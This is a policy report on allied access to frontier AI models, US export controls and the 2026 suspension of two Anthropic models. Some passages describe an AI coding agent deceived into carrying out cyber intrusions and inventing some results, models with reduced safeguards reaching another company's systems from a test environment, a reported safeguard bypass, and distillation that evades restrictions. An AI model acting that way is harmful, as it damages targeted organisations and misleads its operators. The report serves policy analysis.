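# Whether Democratic States Should Coordinate on Access to Frontier AI or Split into Rival Blocs

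## What access to frontier AI means and who controls it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. They write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few firms in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Everyone else uses them on terms that those firms set and the firms' governments can change.

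In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft article that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how an American export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users, including those in allied countries. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. Other democracies can therefore try to agree with Washington and each other on common terms for access, or they can secure it separately, alone or in rival blocs. Much depends on what "access" means, since it can range from using a chat window to having a copy of the model.

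### Levels of access

Ordinary use is the most limited level of access to a frontier AI model. A person types into an app, or a company's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the user sees only the answers. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and adds filters that block others, such as requests for help breaking into a hospital's network.

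Even ordinary use can do serious harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's commercial coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The group told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski add that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that the model invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

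Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. A security team looking for holes in its own network asks a model for much the same help as an intruder would. A developer can therefore give vetted defenders the same model with some of the refusals and filters switched off. These users still don't have their own copy of the model, and the developer can restore the filters or close the account. But mistakes do more harm when safeguards are reduced. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation and the decision to lower the safeguards, and reject the popular account that the models went "rogue". On their reading, a supplier should consider both whether a vetted user is trustworthy and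 how well that user can contain a model.

Pre-release testing gives outsiders access to a model, often an unfinished version, before the public can use it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI. A black-box tester sends queries and reads the outputs, as a customer would. A grey-box tester sees some of the model's internal workings, and a white-box tester sees everything, including the training data and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Greater access allows better testing but makes a leak more damaging. The risks they list include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities and access that persists after it should have ended. Their study concerns private evaluators, but governments also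 test models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to submit its next model.

Having a model's weights gives more control than any other form of access. Whoever has them can run the model without its developer, copy it, and train the safeguards out of it. The holder still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which a machine has to keep in memory to answer at a useful speed. The weights also do not provide the means to train a successor, so the holder's model falls behind as the frontier advances.

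A developer can end ordinary use, vetted use and testing, either by its own choice or on its government's order. The user then loses further access but keeps what it has already gained, such as a list of flaws that it has since repaired. If the user holds the model's weights, a contract can forbid it to keep using them and a licence can set conditions, but no one can remotely remove the weights from its machines.

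### Closed and open-weight models

Developers decide which of these levels of access exist for a given model. They can keep the model closed, holding the weights themselves and selling a service, or release it as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Releasing the weights gives allies and adversaries permanent access at the same time.

The dispute over access would matter much less if open-weight models matched closed ones. How close they come depends on the task. The site Arena (2026) ranks models by users' votes on everyday chat. In November 2026, it gave Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro 1,481 points and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527, and listed the Xiaomi model at about a tenth of Gemini's price. On the usual Elo scale, a 46-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time.

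In cyber security, where governments worry most, the gap is much wider. In July 2026 tests reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, AISI and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. On 41 recent flaws in the V8 software engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than the evaluators did. Kimi K3's one success still means that a model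 anyone can download can take over a weakly defended network from end to end.

Chinese firms make most of the strongest open-weight models, so a democracy that wants the best model no supplier can take away will usually have to choose a Chinese one. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best open American model. The only non-Chinese model in that analysis's open top 25 came from the French company Mistral. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, also reported by The Decoder, put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Woodward and Rogoyski call the open-weight fallback both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume.

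### Services and chips

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. They developed around physical goods, a category that includes the chips that train and run AI models. The exporting state can stop a chip from leaving the country, but once exported, the chip works without the state's approval and the buyer can pass it on. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Some signs of this smuggling appear in trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

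Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and receive only the answers, so the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use the same day. But it often doesn't know who the users are. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Control over a service is therefore faster and more complete than control over chips, but harder to target at particular users.

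Rules about where hardware is located leave open who uses it. A Chinese company that may not import an advanced chip can often rent time on the same chip in another country. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally permit this, subject to sanctions screening and limits on what the customer does with the chip. A common policy on access to models would have to deal with both the location of hardware and who uses it.

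### Who supplies frontier AI

The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to a well-known figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, repeats the figure and adds that companies in the two countries developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models.

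The 90 per cent figure is older than the index in which it appears. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, which in May 2025 placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China, the same shares as in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the underlying data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance. Epoch still thought the distribution broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset.

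Epoch's estimates from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, put 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including Chinese-made chips) and some 18 per cent in the rest of the world. An older estimate put the rest of the world's share at 10 per cent, but the difference doesn't show growth because the older estimate counted known clusters and the newer one tracks shipments. Customs records may also miss some smuggled chips. The country where a data centre is located does not necessarily own it. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

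American firms dominate the top of the model rankings even more heavily. Google, Meta and Anthropic held the first fifteen places on Arena's list in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Models*, which ranks by a general index of capability, had only closed-weight models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its top ten. Different companies lead the two lists, but both are American. There is more variety further down. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable models in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, though it adds that the Korean models are not on a par with the best.

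Pairing the United States and China is slightly misleading for a democracy, because a government that wants the most capable model has to get it from an American company and so depends on Washington. China matters as a rival and as a source of open-weight models.

### Two worries and four arrangements

Washington has a reason to keep that circle small, because each added user may contribute to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors the supplier meant to exclude. Attackers gain another account to hijack and another organisation to infiltrate, and if the user holds the weights, another copy to steal. But excluding allies gives them a reason to stop relying on American AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that more countries are training their own models because they fear a cut-off, and that no country, even among America's closest allies,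 will accept full dependence on American AI.

The level of access affects how serious each of these worries is, but does not remove either. A supplier can cut off an ally's API account at any time, which limits the supplier's risk but means the ally cannot rely on the account. If the supplier hands over the weights instead, the ally's access is secure, but the supplier permanently loses control of them.

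Governments could manage access to frontier AI in roughly four ways. One is common terms, under which the United States and its allies would agree in advance who gets what level of access, under what security conditions, and on what grounds a supplier may withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated guarantees first among their remedies, and CNAS, writing for an American audience, wants access to become "more predictable, transparent, and reliable".

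Present practice is closer to a system in which the United States has first access to the leading models and admits selected states and organisations case by case as trusted partners, using criteria it has not published. This preserves American freedom of action, but allies with access have no assurance that they will get the next model, and excluded allies do not know what they would have to change to be admitted.

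A bloc of middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no developer of frontier models) would build a shared alternative. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool large training runs, computing power and public purchasing, with a focus on industrial AI and robotics. Its goal is modest: enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Brookings acknowledges that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national instruments can supply tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction.

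Or each state can hedge alone, as many already do, by paying for a fallback while still relying on its main supplier. By the middle of 2026, CNAS had counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. Sovereign AI means capability that a state can keep running if foreign suppliers withdraw. Most of the projects are small. Forty per cent of the countries back only one, and about two-thirds of the models that states have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

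A state can combine these arrangements, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend layering guarantees, open-weight models and pooled regional capability. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that states other than the United States and China can choose only between forms of managed dependency. If that is right, the useful way to compare the arrangements is by whom a state would depend on and what it would have left if access stopped.

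Common terms would also need a rule for membership, and not all democracies are American allies or vice versa. A pact of democracies would exclude the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that is a close American security partner and, with Japan, accounts for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending on sovereign AI. If membership depended instead on being an American ally, the pact would exclude Switzerland, a democracy outside all military alliances that has its own model, Apertus. It might also exclude India, a democracy that has no American defence treaty but has more projects in the CNAS index than any other country. Kazakhstan, which is neither a democracy nor a treaty ally, has joined both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and the rival organisation that China launched in July 2026.

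## How the United States grants and withdraws access

The American government can control foreign access to frontier models either by requiring a licence under export law or by asking a developer to hold a model back. It did both in June 2026. Once it had used export law against Anthropic, other developers had good reason to agree to its requests.

### Export law and the AI Diffusion rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute on exports of civilian goods and knowledge that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations that cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a firm in California shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer in its own office,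 the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export.

BIS usually sets licence requirements in published rules. It can also impose one immediately on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips and model weights. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway,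 South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and the eighteen | Almost no restrictions | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle | Most of the world | About 50,000 per country, or 100,000 with a government-to-government agreement | BIS would normally refuse a licence, but top-tier companies could store weights in secure facilities |
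| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the national caps, and data-centre operators in the middle tier could apply for separate allowances. BIS sized those allowances to keep the operators' clusters about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. American operators with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The White House (2025) described the aim in its fact sheet as "keeping frontier training at home".

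BIS looked for governments that had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being passed on, and whose companies would use it to advance shared security interests. It did not choose the eighteen for being democracies or treaty allies. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, made the list, but nineteen of NATO's 32 members did not. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were also left out, so the rule divided a single market in which goods otherwise move freely. Israel and Singapore were also in the middle tier.

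The new control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It also claimed authority over closed models above the threshold that anyone, anywhere, had trained on controlled chips. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, so a middle-tier country that trained its own frontier model might have needed US permission to transfer the weights. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim abroad.

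The rule did not restrict ordinary use, so a company in Warsaw or Singapore could still have sent requests to an American model over the internet.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, though many accounts date the rescission to the announcement. In the meantime it neither enforced the tiers nor replaced them. Middle-tier allies escaped the caps but lost the only published statement of where they stood and how they could improve their position.

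### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations through its own programme, Project Glasswing. The government shifted its attention from chips and weights to what a user could do with a running model. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

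The order gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-security agency CISA 60 days to set up a review of new models. They were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

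The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

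Under the order, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, though reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have a model before anyone else gets it. For a foreign customer outside the group, that second wait could be much longer than the government's review.

The order does not require developers to take part, and it rules out reading its review provisions as authority for a compulsory licence to develop or release a model. The legal commentary site Just Security argues that Trump had no choice, because he cited no statute that would let him impose such a licence and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that the government leaves off the partner list cannot sue under it.

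The order left much for the agencies to settle. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model". It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate or the review was too short to find the risks. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House did not publish it.

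There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the benchmark secret, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance. A company could look up the threshold and know whether it needed a licence. The government could do the same for AI by naming the kinds of capability that trigger a review.

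Allies have a more basic problem, because the order does not mention allied governments. Its examples of organisations that need better defences are American: federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

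### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department bypassed the voluntary process. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter covered two new models: Mythos 5, the company's strongest for cyber security, and Fable 5, a weaker version on general release. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

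Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad, because a French student in Boston also counted as foreign. It had no quick way to tell which users were foreign persons, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

American customers therefore lost the models too. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick to lift the ban. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Foreign users benefited from this pressure because they had lost access alongside people Washington had to listen to. If developers start to verify nationality, a future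 order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be less domestic pressure to reverse it.

The two sides disagreed about why the order was necessary. Rozenshtein gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a company trusted by both sides had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

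Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic said the government's letter had not explained the security concern in detail, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Outside testers, including AISI, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a general bypass. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, but argued that no developer could make a model impossible to bypass, so a recall for each narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases.

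The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government has not published the assessment it says it relied on. The two were already in court over the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order is therefore harder to explain by hacking ability alone, although the alleged weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could account for some of the difference in treatment.

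Washington reversed course in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* by Semafor, which saw the letter. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the partners included more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at an approved American utility could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a British utility had no such permission.

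On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions in a letter seen by Reuters, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, nineteen days after the shutdown. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Allied users regained access on terms that an American company and the American government had negotiated, and either can revise those terms without consulting those users.

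### Whether using a model counts as an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only an answer crosses the border. Lutnick's letter treated this as an export, a position Mayer Brown calls novel. It matters to every foreign user because export law cannot apply to their use if nothing has been exported.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for concern about those users. But the firm found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

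Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, depending on what the government wants to control. Model weights are the easiest case, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people best placed to repair a faulty safeguard. It would not affect ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights.

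The government could instead try to control dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon might meet that definition. This would justify blocking particular answers, but to ban all foreign use on the same basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, objects that the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or any controlled item they would help someone build.

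The department's own record is evidence against its authority over access itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In a 2016 rule, it explained that the mere potential to see controlled technology did not amount to its release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that authority.

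The government could best reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, giving access starts to resemble transferring technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet under the regulations, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is good, but it addresses the law as written, not whether distillation is a serious security problem.

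The government's case is therefore much weaker for remote use than for weights. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. A ruling that remote use is not an export would force the government to get new authority from Congress or rely on developers' cooperation. But Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and reached terms in less than three weeks, so doubts about the order's legality did not keep the service running for allied users.

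### GPT-5.6 and the choice of trusted partners

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without an export order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of Trump, describes both events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

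OpenAI's wording does not make clear how much the government controlled the list. Sharing the names of participants could mean anything from notifying officials to asking their permission. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and describes the recipients as vetted by the government.

In July, CNBC made a stronger claim in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House had started to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. Other outlets repeated the claim. One of these articles, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), cites the same two people, so it adds no independent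 confirmation.

The US government takes part in deciding who gets a model early. The executive order provides for officials to help choose trusted partners, Lutnick's letter approved a group of them for Mythos 5, and OpenAI confirmed that it had limited its launch at the government's request. The evidence is weaker that the government can overrule a developer's choice in ordinary releases, because that claim still rests on CNBC's unnamed sources.

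By August roughly 100 organisations had access under the unpublished criteria, according to De Mooy. She calls the list industrial policy without accountability, because an approved company gets tools that its competitors lack. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join but people outside the administration did not know how the programme worked. An allied government that wanted its banks or power companies on the list could not be sure that foreign organisations were eligible.

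### Who decides, and with what appeal

Who decides on access depends on the instrument. The NSA director decides whether the executive order covers a model, while officials and the developer choose its early users. The Commerce Department can issue an "is informed" export letter with very little consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but such a letter does not need their formal agreement. Kessler told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Although the State Department manages relations with allies, Lutnick did not have to consult it before cutting off their access.

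Kessler insisted that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, was responsible for the assessment work. De Mooy writes that the administration had reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. If so, outsiders have lost one of their few ways to check such claims.

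The same hearing showed how the voluntary framework and the export power work together. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, while the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. Participation is legally voluntary, but a developer that declines now has to weigh the risk of receiving a letter like Anthropic's. The think tank accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but it objects to a president making such decisions in secret and without limits set by Congress.

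The executive order gives developers no appeal, though they can negotiate with officials, as Anthropic did, or go to court over an export order. De Mooy proposes that the government give written reasons for a restriction, explain how a developer can get it lifted, and allow an appeal to a different authority. She would also let a model go ahead automatically if the review period ends without a decision. She judges the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out how it works. Allied governments would need the same information to plan around American models, and they have even less standing to demand it.

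The rules published since then deal mostly with hardware. On 19 November BIS introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The agency said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The BIS (2026) announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips because Trump had told agencies in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 of the chips that the Diffusion rule used for its national caps. The controls now cover large-scale rental by Chinese companies, which was previously a wide gap.

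This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because its licence requirement applies to physical chips, so BIS does not have to treat remote use as an export. It also affects several American partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new licence requirements, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Chip designers based in Israel also face new obstacles. These governments can at least read the requirements, and the public has 60 days to comment on them.

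The November rule removed the control on closed model weights and the claim over foreign models trained on American chips. BIS has not replaced either, but Commerce can still send another private letter. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House asked in September for American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AISI tests them.

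The White House Accord that six technology companies signed that month does not fill the gap either. It is voluntary and concerns how the companies supervise their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates for its first steps on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. None of the announced steps concerns which foreign users may have access to a model, or how much warning they would get before losing it.

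## How far wider access spreads dangerous capabilities

Washington defended its June order as a way to keep dangerous hacking abilities from hostile users. The same reasoning can apply to allies, since any of them might leak a model. The added danger from giving another ally access depends on the form of access and on how soon an adversary would have the same capability without a leak.

### The case for restriction

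A supplier can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back stolen model weights. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI and persuasion, notes that someone who steals a centrifuge or uranium ore has only what he took, while someone who steals weights can copy them across the internet. A theft from one careless holder can therefore spread the model widely, even if every other holder protects its copy.

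The threat of retaliation gives a state reason not to attack a power grid, but it does little to deter some of the people who might use a leaked model, such as terrorists who may welcome retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing great-power rivalry over AI, argues that even bitter rivals gain little if rogue actors seize AI chips or model weights. Its remedies include export controls, tighter information security, customer checks and filters on model outputs.

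Attacks are getting cheaper too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress against a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, an attacker can try hundreds of targets and accept a low success rate. A critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Delaying release by a few months might let the hospital repair its systems first.

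The case for restricting access holds only if each added partner makes a leak noticeably more likely and the restriction delays the capability's spread long enough to be useful. Both conditions can be met even if allies are trustworthy and the capability eventually spreads.

### How a capability reaches an adversary

The simplest way to misuse a model is to open an account. The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic detected the campaign that September and was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored it. The operators built a framework that directed Anthropic's coding agent to scout networks, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and sort the stolen data. They targeted organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Independent analysts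 noted that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. What was new was how the attackers coordinated the tools and how much work the model did.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* presents the case as the company's own account. Anthropic has some interest in making its models look powerful and its monitoring look effective, though the disclosure also showed that the group had got past its safeguards. If the account is right, the attackers used a commercial product and needed neither the model's weights nor a place on a list of trusted partners. Anthropic could detect them because the product ran as a service it controlled.

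An adversary that stole a model's weights would gain much more than it could from queries, because it could run the model unobserved. But it would have to steal them from somewhere that holds a copy, normally the developer or its cloud provider if the model is closed. Letting an ally query the model does not create another copy to steal.

A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. Just Security quotes a disclosure alleging that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to automatically collect American models' answers, and evaded OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both identified DeepSeek as a distiller. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and would benefit from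 government action against it. IAPS also gives governments a reason to care where the copied abilities end up, citing an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 that found the armed forces seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, in operations.

Developers can limit suspicious accounts, but a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts in many countries. The American research organisation RAND argues in *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. If a model is on general sale, keeping a few allied governments off a partner list would do little to prevent distillation. If it is not on sale, any partner's account could still supply answers for training a copy, but a supplier that knows all its users should more easily notice one who asks millions of questions.

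Diversion means that an approved partner passes its access on, intentionally or not. An employee might sell a login, or a contractor might share an account with an office in another country. The supplier can still see the requests and cut them off, which it cannot do with a smuggled chip.

In a commentary on the June order, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote that China had "reportedly" accessed Mythos. It named no source and did not explain when or how this happened or what kind of access China obtained, so the claim could refer to one stolen login or to something far more serious. Without those details, it is not evidence that partners leak, and it should carry much less weight than GTG-1002, for which the developer at least published an account. CEPA mentions the episode to show that restrictions can be circumvented, and if the claim is true, restricting Mythos to a small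 group of users did not keep China out.

Finally, a rival can reproduce a capability with its own engineers, chips and data. This requires no access to the original model, so denying an ally access does not prevent it.

The table shows how much adding an ally contributes to each route, assuming that the supplier already sells ordinary use of the model widely and that the ally's vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards.

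| Route | Ordinary use | Vetted use | Pre-release testing | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of accounts | Little, since an adversary can sign up elsewhere | More, because a hijacked account has fewer limits | Some, because the model is not yet public | The holder can use the model without the supplier seeing it |
| Theft of weights | None | None | None, unless the tester handles the weights | A new place to steal them from |
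| Distillation | Little | Some, because the model refuses less | Some, usually limited by the number of queries | The supplier can no longer limit the number of answers |
| Diversion | Little | Some, but the supplier can cut it off | Some, but the supplier can cut it off | Permanent |
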